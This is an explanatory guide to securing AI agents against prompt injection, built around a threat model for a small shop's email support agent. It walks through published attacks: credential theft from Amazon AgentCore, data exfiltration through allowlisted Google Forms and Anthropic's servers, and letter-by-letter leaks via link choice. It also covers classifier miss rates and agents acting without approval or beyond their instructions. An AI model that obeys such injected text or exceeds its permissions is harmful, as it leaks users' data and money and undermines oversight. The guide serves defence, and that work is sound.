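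Willison was more guarded about the Trajectory Labs result, saying he "would love to believe" that Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude. His doubt is reasonable. In the coding test, attacks on Opus 5 had a low average success rate but still succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios, and Mythos 5 was strong in one setting and weak in another. Both patterns fit Ye and colleagues' view that models mostly memorise known attacks better than the view that they have a general ability to tell data from instructions.

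Added safeguards make up for some of these weaknesses, but not always all of them. Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards in Claude for Chrome cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, while the old ones had cut it only to 7.6%. In the July coding test, screening tool results reduced the number of scenarios in which attackers beat Opus 5 from 13 to 4. For Mythos 5, the number rose from 8 to 11 with screening, but the success rate per attempt fell slightly, so differences of a few scenarios may be noise.

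The disagreement matters less when a builder considers each decision separately. The measured differences between models are large enough to guide the choice of model, and a company that moved its agent from Luna to Opus 5 would very likely suffer fewer successful attacks. To decide what the agent may do unsupervised, the company would need to know how often attacks succeed against its own agent when the attackers have studied that agent, and nobody has published such a rate.

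The owners can still work out what a given rate would mean for them. If the agent followed one injection in a thousand and received 20 independent attempts a year, the chance of at least one success would be about 2% a year. The owners could accept that risk if the worst outcome were an undeserved £30 refund, but they might not if it were a stranger obtaining every customer's home address.

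## Drawing up a threat model for an agent service

The shop's owners can only weigh up a 2% yearly chance of a bad outcome if they have thought of that outcome. A threat model is a written account of what is worth attacking in a service, who might attack it, by what route and with what result. Drawing one up takes five steps:

1. List everything worth stealing, changing or exhausting.
2. List every input and everyone who can write to it.
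3. List every action the agent can take and everyone it could harm.
4. Connect inputs to actions. Each connection is a path that an attacker might use.
5. Rank the paths by likelihood and loss.

Leaving attacks until the fourth step helps because people who start with attacks they have heard of tend to consider only those. An owner who has just read about stolen passwords might check whether the agent can reach any, find that it can't, and overlook that it can give away money.

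### A full description of the shop's agent

Suppose the shop has 3,000 past customers and receives about 40 emails a day, half of them with a link. The harness starts a new run for each email. It gives the model the owners' instructions, the email and any notes the agent has saved about the sender. It discards attachments, so customers send photographs as links. The agent shares a cloud account with the shop's bookkeeping agent, which customers cannot contact.

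In the first version, before the owners add any limits, the agent has five tools.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | An order number, name or email address | Returns matching orders, with home addresses and delivery notes |
| Open a link | Any web address | Fetches the page and returns its text |
| Issue a refund | An order number and an amount | Pays that amount to the card used for the order |
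| Send an email | Any recipient and any text | Sends it from the shop's support address |
| Save a note | A customer's name and any text | Adds the text to later runs about that customer |

The owners instruct the agent to discuss an order only with the person who placed it and never to refund more than the order price, but no code enforces either rule.

### What is at stake, and who can write to the agent

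A thief might want the money in the shop's payment account (usually about £4,000), the customers' names and home addresses, or the harness's credentials for the payment service, mailbox and cloud account. An attacker could also alter the agent's saved notes or misrepresent the shop's views, since every reply goes out in its name. It is easier to forget that an attacker could use up the model budget, get the mailbox suspended (as Google suspended Irarrázaval's), or take up the time of the three people who also pack the kettles.

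When listing the inputs, the owners should ask who chose the words in each one, regardless of which system now stores them. Anyone can write an email and choose the sender name it shows. Whoever controls a linked page can change its text, even after the customer has sent the link. Customers typed the names and delivery notes in the order records, so anyone who places an order can write to the shop's database. The agent wrote the saved notes, but often in words that a customer supplied. These four inputs are untrusted. Only the owners can write the standing instructions and the tools' descriptions.

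### Who may ask for each action

Different actions can harm different people. A false refund costs the owners money, while a leaked address could endanger a customer who has a violent former partner. Besides listing actions and victims, a threat model needs something that Meta's support assistant lacked.

In May 2026, Meta's assistant added strangers' email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts, which let the strangers reset the passwords and get in. Meta needed a check, in code, that the person asking owned the account. A threat model that described the danger as "someone manipulates the assistant" would have led Meta to train the assistant to resist manipulation, which wouldn't have helped because the attackers didn't need to manipulate it.

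OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Security teams therefore have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. Beside each action, the owners can also write who is entitled to ask for it and what code checks that the request comes from that person. For refunds and order lookups at the shop, the person entitled is the customer who placed the order, but no code checks that the request comes from them. An order number doesn't prove it, since the number may be printed on the parcel.

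### What the agent's credentials allow

The list of actions can also be too short. Builders naturally list an agent's tools, but its credentials may permit much more than the tools were designed to do.

On 8 October 2026 the security company Zenity published *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), which describes an attack of the same name on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents in Amazon's cloud. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, where an internal service supplies temporary credentials for the agent's role, its set of permissions in the cloud account. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with an ordinary tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own credentials and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack worked equally well with a tool for running system commands.

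The credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer, so the damage depended on what the role allowed. Amazon's default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could download the other agents' source code, read users' private conversations, retrieve keys to connected services and call internal agents that should never have been public. They also wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory, telling them to fetch and obey a page from the attacker before each answer. The altered memory would outlast the stolen credentials, which would expire within hours.

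Amazon disputes that this is a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson called what the research showed "expected and documented behavior". Zenity had reported the credential theft on 25 December 2025 and the overly broad role on 12 January. In February Amazon moved agents to a newer version of the credential service, which made the theft harder, and in April it closed the report on the theft as "informative". The role was unchanged on 22 June. By 29 September, Zenity found that the role no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read private conversations or fetch stored secrets.

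Amazon is right that a customer could always have written a narrower role, but small teams often keep the defaults. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) demonstrated in June how attackers could exploit the overly permissive default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit. Unit 42 found that a single launch command in the toolkit created the role, the agent's memory store and the other parts the agent needed, so a builder could deploy an agent without reading what the role allowed. Amazon eventually narrowed the role, which suggests that something was wrong with it.

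The problem extends beyond Amazon. In July, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that one compromised agent on Google's platform could take over every other agent in its project. That attack required permission to edit something in the project, whereas AgentCorruption began with a chat message.

The shop's link tool accepts any address, possibly including internal ones that only the agent's machine can reach. If the agent has a broad role, an email could lead it to reveal credentials that also give access to the bookkeeping agent. The owners might have left that agent out of the threat model because no stranger can write to it. They should therefore record what each credential allows and what else is in the account. Amazon has begun to make this easier by previewing separate identities for agents, as KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock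 Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported in December.

### Aids for finding the dangerous paths

Four untrusted inputs and five tools give 20 pairs, and some attacks use several tools in a row. Security specialists have published shortcuts for finding the combinations that matter, but each works well on only some of the shop's problems and misses others.

Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send that data out. An agent with all three, like the shop's, can read a hostile instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. The trifecta is useful for finding the routes by which data could leave. Removing the agent's email tool, for example, wouldn't be enough to break the combination, because the agent could still put a customer's address into a URL and open it.

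Willison offered the trifecta as a warning about data theft, so it doesn't help with refunds. A customer who gets £900 back on a £30 kettle hasn't stolen any data or needed a channel for sending it. Owners who removed one of the three capabilities and stopped there would leave the £4,000 exposed.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more. Its example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new mail from various senders, searches the user's existing inbox and sends replies. Until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session:

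- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision. "Changes state" includes paying out money, so the rule covers the inflated refund, which the trifecta does not.

The rule works badly for the Remoteli.io bot, which read strangers' tweets and posted replies but had no private data. The bot had only two of the rule's three properties, and the diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any two of them "Safe", yet the bot threatened people in its company's name. Counting the company's Twitter account as a sensitive system could fix this, but the builder would then have to know in advance which systems matter, and a threat model is supposed to establish much of that.

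Applying the rule one session at a time creates another gap. Suppose a hostile email makes the shop's agent save a note. A month later, a run about the same customer has access to the note, the order records and the email tool. If the owners classify the note as one of their own records, that run seems to have no untrusted input and satisfies the rule.

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This method comes closest to connecting inputs with actions, since the builder links each source to every sink it could affect. The analysis covers the refund, the data leak and the bot's tweets without a special rule for any of them.

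A flood of messages can do harm without reaching a sink in this sense. Irarrázaval's assistant refused every request for its secrets, but reading the emails still cost $500. The method also depends on correctly classifying each tool as a source, a sink or both. The shop's owners might well list the link tool only as a source because it brings in strangers' text, but AgentCorruption used a web tool as a sink, to fetch credentials and send them away.

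OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The list is most useful at the end, for checking whether the owners have forgotten whole categories of risk. At the shop, they might find they had left out the saved notes, or a tool they plan to buy from an outside supplier.

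The list of threats won't remind builders of the customer who falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken. This is probably the shop's most frequent loss, even though nobody has hijacked the agent and it uses the refund tool as the owners intended. The categories also overlap. AgentCorruption, for example, involves at least misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory, so the number of entries that apply to a service doesn't measure its danger.

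### The shop's paths in order

The table combines the five steps. The likelihoods are rough judgements about an imaginary shop, and the losses assume the first version of the tools.

| Path | Who writes the input | What the agent does | Who loses what | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email targets other customers' data | Anyone with the support address | Looks up orders and emails the results | Up to 3,000 customers lose their privacy; the shop loses their trust | Low |
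| A hostile link | Whoever controls the page | Obeys the page, and may give away the cloud credentials | Customers lose their data; the owners may lose control of both agents | Low |
| A delivery note or saved note contains an instruction | A customer with one cheap order | Obeys it in a later run | The same people as in the two paths above | Very low |
| A customer injects an inflated refund | A customer with an order | Pays more than the order price | The owners lose up to £4,000 | Medium |
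| A flood of messages | Anyone with a script | Reads and answers each one | The owners pay about $500 per 6,000 emails; customers wait for answers | Medium |
| A customer lies to get a false refund | A customer with an order | Refunds an intact kettle | The owners lose about £30 each time | High |
| An offensive reply becomes public | A prankster who posts a screenshot | Writes something insulting or absurd | The owners lose some reputation and perhaps sales | Medium |

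Irarrázaval's bill works out at about eight cents an email, so a flood of 100,000 emails would cost over $8,000, more than the shop keeps in its payment account.

The usual way to rank risks is to multiply likelihood by loss. Suppose the shop pays two undeserved £30 refunds a month, or £720 a year. Suppose a leak of the whole customer list would cost £50,000 and has a 2% chance of happening each year. Its expected cost is £1,000 a year, so it ranks above the false refunds. If the chance is 0.2%, the expected cost is £100 a year and the order reverses. The owners can count false refunds, but they have no way to tell whether the chance of a leak is 2% or 0.2%.

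So the table puts the losses that the shop might not survive first, even when they seem unlikely. The rest can be ranked by both likelihood and loss, and a mistake in their order does less harm. A shop that sold toys or depended on a well-known brand could reasonably rank the offensive reply higher. The owners should also name each path, because one limit on a tool may block several of them.

### What to rank low or leave out

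A threat model that includes everything is too long for three people to use. The shop can rank injections on random web pages very low, because ordinary links rarely lead to one. Emails with instructions for someone else's spam filter are more likely to arrive but should do little harm. The owners can stop worrying about theft of their standing instructions if they keep secrets out of them and assume everyone has read them.

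Some attacks need an ability the agent doesn't have. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reported that researchers at Tenet Security found a way to trick coding agents into running an attacker's code. The shop's agent has no tool for running code, so the owners can leave this attack out of the threat model. They can also leave out theft by one of the three owners, who could already issue refunds without the agent. A break-in at the model's supplier is possible, but it matters more when choosing a supplier than when designing the refund tool.

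The owners should write down why they left each threat off the list, because the reason may stop applying. If they later let the agent unpack customers' archives, code execution belongs on the list again. Suppliers can also change a ready-made agent. Willison described OpenAI as "furiously iterating" on ChatGPT Work, an agent product it announced in July 2026. A shop using such a product might find that an attack path it had ruled out in July was open by September, though nobody at the shop had changed anything.

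### Attackers who use AI agents

Two common reasons for ranking an attack path low become weaker when attackers have their own agents: the path would be tedious to find, or nobody would take that much trouble over a small shop. The automated tools that the NCSC described in November search exhaustively and cost little to run. In the AI Security Institute's July test, an agent attacked an unrelated project because the project's text contained the right keywords. An attacker's agent could try an instruction in the delivery note of every shop that has such a field.

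Attacks that need many steps also deserve more weight than they usually get. Suppose an attack on the shop needs five steps, each with an even chance of working. A person who tries the whole chain once has about a 3% chance of success. Software that can try each step up to ten times succeeds more than 99% of the time, if the tries are independent and nobody notices the failures. Those assumptions favor the attacker, but the calculation shows why needing five steps is a poor reason to dismiss a path like AgentCorruption.

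At the shop, this would raise the likelihood of the note paths from very low to low and make the hostile link and the flood more likely. It would affect the false refund less, because a customer still has to buy a kettle, though AI can write the complaint and fake the photograph of the damage. The possible losses stay the same because they depend on what the agent can reach, but an attacker's agent may cause them faster, and the owners can't respond during the third of the day when they are asleep.

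The evidence for these adjustments is indirect, because neither the NCSC nor the AI Security Institute described an injection that worked. It seems sensible to move paths up one grade, but not to assume that every path is now likely.

### Why accidents belong in the same table

An agent can cause most of the losses in the table without an attacker. According to HackerNoobTips (2026), a security tutorial site, Meta confirmed in March that one of its internal agents had posted advice on a company forum without human approval. The advice was bad, and it set off a series of events that exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

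The shop's agent might confuse two customers called Smith and send one the other's address. It might issue the same refund twice because the payment service was slow to confirm the first. If a customer's mailbox sends automatic holiday replies and the agent answers each one, the exchange could continue all night. The owners would then face the same bill as if someone had flooded the agent with messages on purpose.

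The owners can add these to the table as further causes of the same losses, leaving the attacker column blank. This often changes the ranking. A leak of one address through confusion is much more likely than a theft of all 3,000, and checking that the person asking placed the order would help against both. Listing these causes also helps when the owners disagree about whether anyone would attack them, because a limit on refunds is worth having even if nobody does.

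Accidents are easier to estimate than attacks. The owners can run a few hundred old emails through the agent, with the refund and email tools disconnected, and count the mistakes. They can't infer much about attacks from a low count, because the customers who wrote those emails weren't looking for wording that makes the agent fail.

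## Limiting what a successful injection can do

Once the shop's owners have ranked the losses, they can limit what the agent is able to do when it obeys an attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could cause. Safeguards and training have steadily lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because people give agents more access.

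The most dependable limits are deterministic controls, which ordinary code or infrastructure enforces whatever the model outputs. They matter most when nothing in an attack looks suspicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have stopped the attack.

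### Permissions, credentials, sandboxes and caps

A permission check in code compares the person the agent is working for with the owner of the record it is trying to access. After breaking into the Y Combinator agents, Brandel recommended that the harness attach that person's identity to each tool call, so that an injected prompt can't make the model change it.

The shop has no login, so its harness can identify customers only by the sender's email address, which attackers can sometimes forge. The owners can work around this by no longer letting the agent choose the recipient in the email tool, and having the tool always reply to the address on the order. Someone who forges a customer's address can still make the agent look up that customer's order, but the reply goes to the real customer.

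Credentials need limits too. The refund tool needs a key to the payment service, but the model doesn't, so the harness can keep the key and add it after the model proposes a call. The key should expire soon and have narrow permissions, for instance to refund existing orders but not to pay new recipients. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, similarly keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own keychain and gives the agent's virtual machine a token with reduced rights that lasts one session and can be cancelled separately. Limiting what a credential can do probably matters more than making it expire soon. The credentials stolen in Zenity's AgentCorruption attack expired within hours, but that was long enough to rewrite other agents' memories.

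A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections that a running program can reach. Anthropic uses a different kind for each of its products. In the claude.ai chat, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. Claude Code works on the developer's own machine, where the operating system lets it read files but blocks it from writing outside the project folder and, by default, from connecting to the network. This sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask the user before each harmless step. Cowork is for people who may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so it runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

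Isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. When all of Cowork ran inside the virtual machine, any startup failure made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. And a sandbox protects the user only once it is running. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hostile project could run code before the user answered. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code read the settings later.

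Some builders instead list safe commands that an agent can run without approval. Snowflake's coding agent had one common file-reading command on its list, and the hostile README mentioned earlier exploited this by nesting a download inside that command. Willison distrusts such lists and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do. That assumption is a reason to use a sandbox, which doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous command.

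Caps limit how much an agent can do, or how often. The shop could limit its refund tool to the price of the order, one refund per order, and £150 a day in total. The daily total has to count across runs, because each email starts a new run and an attacker can send as many emails as they like. A cap works without anyone deciding which requests are honest. It also helps against floods of messages, which researchers have neglected. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defences against prompt injection and found none that protects a service's availability. Builders may have to set the caps on ready-made tools themselves. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, *Web fetch tool*, developers can set a maximum number of fetches for the tool Claude uses to read web pages, but there is no default limit.

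### How outgoing limits fail and get repaired

Willison considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest of the lethal trifecta's three ingredients to restrict without making an agent much less useful. The usual method is an allowlist, a list of the only addresses the agent or the user's browser may contact. Three disclosures from 2026 show how data can leave despite such rules.

An allowlist did not stop the mail assistant Superhuman AI from leaking dozens of emails while summarising an inbox. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published by PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI products for security flaws, explains how the attack got past it. The list limited which sites the user's browser could contact, but it included the domain that hosts Google Docs. Google Forms uses the same domain and accepts answers submitted through a web address. The hostile email made the assistant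 put the contents of other emails into the address of the attacker's form and present that address as an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form. The user didn't have to click anything or even open the hostile email.

Removing Google's domain from the browser's list would have closed only one route. Superhuman's assistant could also open web pages at any address to answer questions, so an attacker could make it request a page on their own server with private data in the address. The browser's list could not block that request because it came from the agent's own tool. A builder therefore has to limit every component that can make a request.

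PromptArmor reported the first flaws on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday and deployed its first fix the next day. PromptArmor found more problems in January, and Superhuman released the last patches on 11 January. Other companies had made the same mistake. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes an attack that sent a user's emails from OpenAI's Codex to a Google Form in the same way. PromptArmor reported the flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI has fixed it.

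Cowork's allowlist was much stricter, but it had to include Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Cowork's release in January. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a Word document containing instructions, hidden in tiny white text, to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic using the attacker's key. Because Anthropic's servers were on the allowlist, the upload went through, and the file arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account. The main demonstration used Haiku, a small model, but Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in a separate test. Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw before Cowork existed, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

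Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it permits every action available at that address. Its fix was a proxy, a program inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic and passes only those carrying the session's own token. The proxy therefore rejects an upload that uses an attacker's key. Anthropic had to put the proxy inside the virtual machine because, at its servers, requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's.

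Claude's web-fetching tool let the model open an address only if the user had supplied it or an earlier search or fetch had returned it. As Willison (2026) explains, this blocks the ordinary attack, in which an injection tells the model to add private data to the end of an address and open it.

The researcher Ayush Paul found that links inside fetched pages also counted as permitted addresses. Paul's page offered a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each link led to a page with another set. Paul's server recorded which links Claude opened, which could reveal the user's name, home city and employer one letter at a time. The page showed this content only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. As a result, Claude can no longer click through from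 a contents page to an article unless the user or a search supplies the article's address.

Any choice an attacker can observe carries information. One choice among *n* links reveals up to log₂ *n* bits, or about 4.7 bits for 26 links. If a hostile email contained 1,000 links and the shop's agent opened one after looking up an order, that choice could reveal three digits of a customer's phone number. A rule that limits the agent to links in the email would not prevent this.

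Even a message to the agent's own user can leak data. In May, according to Willison, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval. The email could include an image from an outside server, so data could leak by the same route as at Superhuman. The shop can avoid this by having the agent reply in plain text.

### What Lockdown Mode blocks

OpenAI offers outgoing limits as a setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced it for organisations in February 2026 and described it as deterministic. It began to reach personal accounts in June. The table follows OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, as it stood in December.

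| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT can't retrieve them |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Downloading files to analyse | Off |
| Apps on personal and small business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
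| Apps in managed workspaces | Whatever the administrator has enabled |
| Uploaded files and memory | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

Because the setting restricts ChatGPT to stored pages, ChatGPT doesn't need to contact a page's owner to read it, so an attacker who owns the page can't receive data in the request. The stored copy can still contain the attacker's text. OpenAI says the setting does not keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads, and that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

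Apps are the largest opening in a managed workspace. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app is fairly safe because it changes nothing an outsider could observe, but posting somewhere an attacker can read would be another way to leak data. Users with personal accounts can also switch the mode off for one chat.

Willison approves of the mode because it doesn't rely on an AI system that a clever attack could subvert. He also points out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI recommends it only for people and organisations with sensitive data, since everyone else would lose useful features for little gain.

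The shop couldn't run its agent in Lockdown Mode, which switches off agent mode. Blocking outgoing data also wouldn't stop a false refund.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Even with these limits, the model chooses its next step after reading untrusted text. Some designs prevent this by fixing the steps before the agent reads any such text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) collects several of them. In the most restrictive, the model only picks an action from a fixed menu and never sees the result. In a less restrictive one, the model writes a plan from the user's request, then carries it out without adding steps.

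The dual-model pattern divides the work between a planner, which receives only trusted instructions and can call tools, and a reader, which receives untrusted text but has no tools. The harness stores the reader's answer under a name, such as "order number", and the planner can use that name to pass the value to a tool without reading it. The pattern fails if the planner reads the answer and trusts it. Anthropic warns that an agent which trusts a helper's report more than the text behind it creates a new route for injections.

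CaMeL, a design from 2025, has the planner write its plan as a program. Wang and colleagues class it among the defences that control how information flows through an agent, and note that it needs a code interpreter to run the plan. Suppose the shop used this design, and a customer's email asked for £900 back on a £30 kettle and a copy of the customer list:

1. The planner receives the owners' standing instruction but not the email. It writes a program that finds out what the customer wants, fetches the order, refunds its price if the kettle arrived broken, and sends a reply.
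2. The interpreter runs the program and passes the email to the reader, which may return only an order number and a reason from a short list.
3. The interpreter records that both values came from the customer. It fetches the order, and a rule lets it continue only if the order belongs to that customer.
4. The program takes the refund from the order record, so the tool pays £30. The figure of £900 never gets into the call.
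5. The interpreter sends the reply to the address on the order. No step sends the customer list, and the reader has no way to add one.

The injection may still fool the reader completely at step 2. The reader could then report that an intact kettle was broken, and the customer would get £30, the same amount a convincing lie would have got them.

The design is less useful when a customer emails a request the program wasn't written to handle. If the customer wanted to swap the kettle for a blue one and have it sent to a sister, for example, the agent would have to pass the request to a person. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences, including CaMeL, can't support context-dependent tasks, in which the agent must decide its next step from what it reads. ACE and PFI, which also keep untrusted data away from the planner, have the same limitation, though PFI can handle such tasks with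 a person's help. Wang and colleagues count DRIFT, a similar design, among the seven defences that can support them.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks of this kind, though not CaMeL. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, and Melon almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. Progent did this partly by refusing so much that the agent completed fewer than 30% of its legitimate tasks. Neither defence did much to stop attacks that changed a value in a permitted call, such as the account number in a bank transfer. An agent with Task Shield, which uses a model to check each action against the user's request, took about three times as long as one with no defence. All these tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is well behind current models, so the exact figures are out of date. Attacks that change values should remain a problem with newer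 models, because a rule about which tools an agent may call doesn't establish where an account number came from.

The shop can get much of CaMeL's benefit without CaMeL by taking the refund amount from the order record and sending the reply to the address on file. Fully separating planning from reading makes more sense for an agent with many tools, because no one can write a specific check for every combination of them.

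### Filters and approval as a second layer

Input filters and approval by a human or classifier rely on judgement, so each will sometimes be wrong. They can still catch attacks that the deterministic limits allow, such as one that makes the agent send a customer an abusive reply.

An input filter examines text before the model acts on it. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, a filter built on a language model failed to stop a hostile form submission that made a sales agent email customer records to the attacker. Simpler measures, such as delimiters around untrusted text or an extra warning in the prompt, added almost no delay in Wang and colleagues' tests but gave negligible protection. Filters can also block honest customers whose wording resembles an attack, such as one who writes "ignore my last email and just refund me."

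Asking a person to approve each action can give less protection than expected, because people get used to clicking "yes". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to decisions that are less frequent and more substantial. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

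Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. The process has several steps:

1. A scan checks web pages, files and tool results for injected instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to Claude's context.
2. When Claude proposes an action, the user's own permission rules apply first. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
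3. The classifier compares the action with what the user asked for. It blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and it is designed never to approve sending secrets or code to an outsider.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

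Anthropic commissioned a study to compare the classifier with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

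Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so adding a tired person to the classifier gains almost nothing. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had already decided to promote auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't hurt them. People guarding their own files might be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful to close a gap of 75 percentage points.

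Auto mode would have let through the remaining 11%, which was 116 commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. An injection first has to make the model propose the command, so 11% isn't the success rate of attacks on Claude Code. The approval rate could also exceed 11% if an attacker looks for the kinds of command that the classifier misses. If an attacker got the model to propose five commands, each with an independent 11% chance of approval, there would be about a 44% chance that at least one would run.

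Other tests gave different miss rates because they used different actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. An earlier version missed about 17% of actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions with no attacker involved, and blocked roughly 0.4% of harmless commands. These numbers are consistent with the failure of all 720 injection attempts, because those attacks had to get past both the model and the classifier.

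Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

A classifier can also block an agent's attempt to stop an attack. In Rehberger's attack on auto mode, which worked in up to 80% of attempts according to The Next Web, Claude sometimes noticed that it had started a malicious program and tried to stop it, but in a few runs auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger advised running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no cloud credentials within reach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

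That recommendation fits the study if such reviews are rare. OpenAI likewise designs its agents to ask before important actions, such as a purchase, and tells users to check the details. At the shop, a person might approve two unusual refunds a day. The approval screen should take the amount and the order directly from the tool call, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

### The shop's agent with limits in place

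The owners can now rebuild the five tools. None of the new limits depends on the model recognising an attack.

| Tool | New limit | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | Returns only orders placed from the sender's email address | Customers who write from another address wait for a person |
| Open a link | Opens one link from the email before any order lookup, in a sandbox that can't reach internal addresses | The agent can't open a second page of photographs |
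| Issue a refund | Pays at most the order price, once per order, and £150 a day in total | After a bad delivery, some customers wait until the next day |
| Send an email | Sends plain text to the address on the order | The agent can't write to couriers or suppliers |
| Save a note | Attaches a phrase from a fixed list to an order | Unusual details go unrecorded |

If someone writes before buying anything, the run contains no order, so the tool can safely reply to the sender. The owners also move the bookkeeping agent to a separate cloud account and limit the support agent's cloud role to the permissions these tools need.

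An attacker can now do little through the two most damaging paths in the threat model. A stranger who asks for the customer list gets nothing, because the lookup tool can't return it. A stranger who forges a customer's address can bring that customer's order into the run, but the reply goes to the customer. The hostile link can still influence what the agent does next, but the harness opens it before the run contains any private data or even the saved notes. The agent can't open another link later, so its choice of link can't reveal private data. The sandbox can't reach the agent's cloud credentials.

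The delayed attacks also stop being useful to an attacker. A delivery note now appears only in runs about the customer who wrote it, so it can do no more than that customer's emails could. Saved notes can't contain an instruction, because the agent picks them from a list that the owners wrote.

An injected refund can't exceed the price of the order, so the customer who tried for £900 gets £30. If someone hijacked every run for a day, the shop would lose £150 instead of the £4,000 in its account. Refunds still go only to the card used for the order, so a forger could trigger an unwanted refund for somebody else but couldn't collect it.

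Customers can still falsely claim that their kettles are broken, and these claims will probably cost the shop more than any injection. The owners could demand a photograph each time, but AI can fake photographs, and the demand would annoy honest customers. The agent could also still send an offensive reply. Fixed templates would prevent this, but worried customers would then get form letters. A filter on outgoing replies is a reasonable compromise because an insult that gets through would do the shop little harm.

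A daily budget keeps a flood of messages from running up an unlimited bill. At about eight cents an email, $20 a day pays for 250 emails, roughly six times the shop's normal traffic. But once an attacker has used up the budget, real customers get no answer until the next day. A group of people with false claims could use up the refund cap in the same way. The caps replace a large loss of money with a delay, which is usually better for a shop whose three owners can answer some emails themselves.

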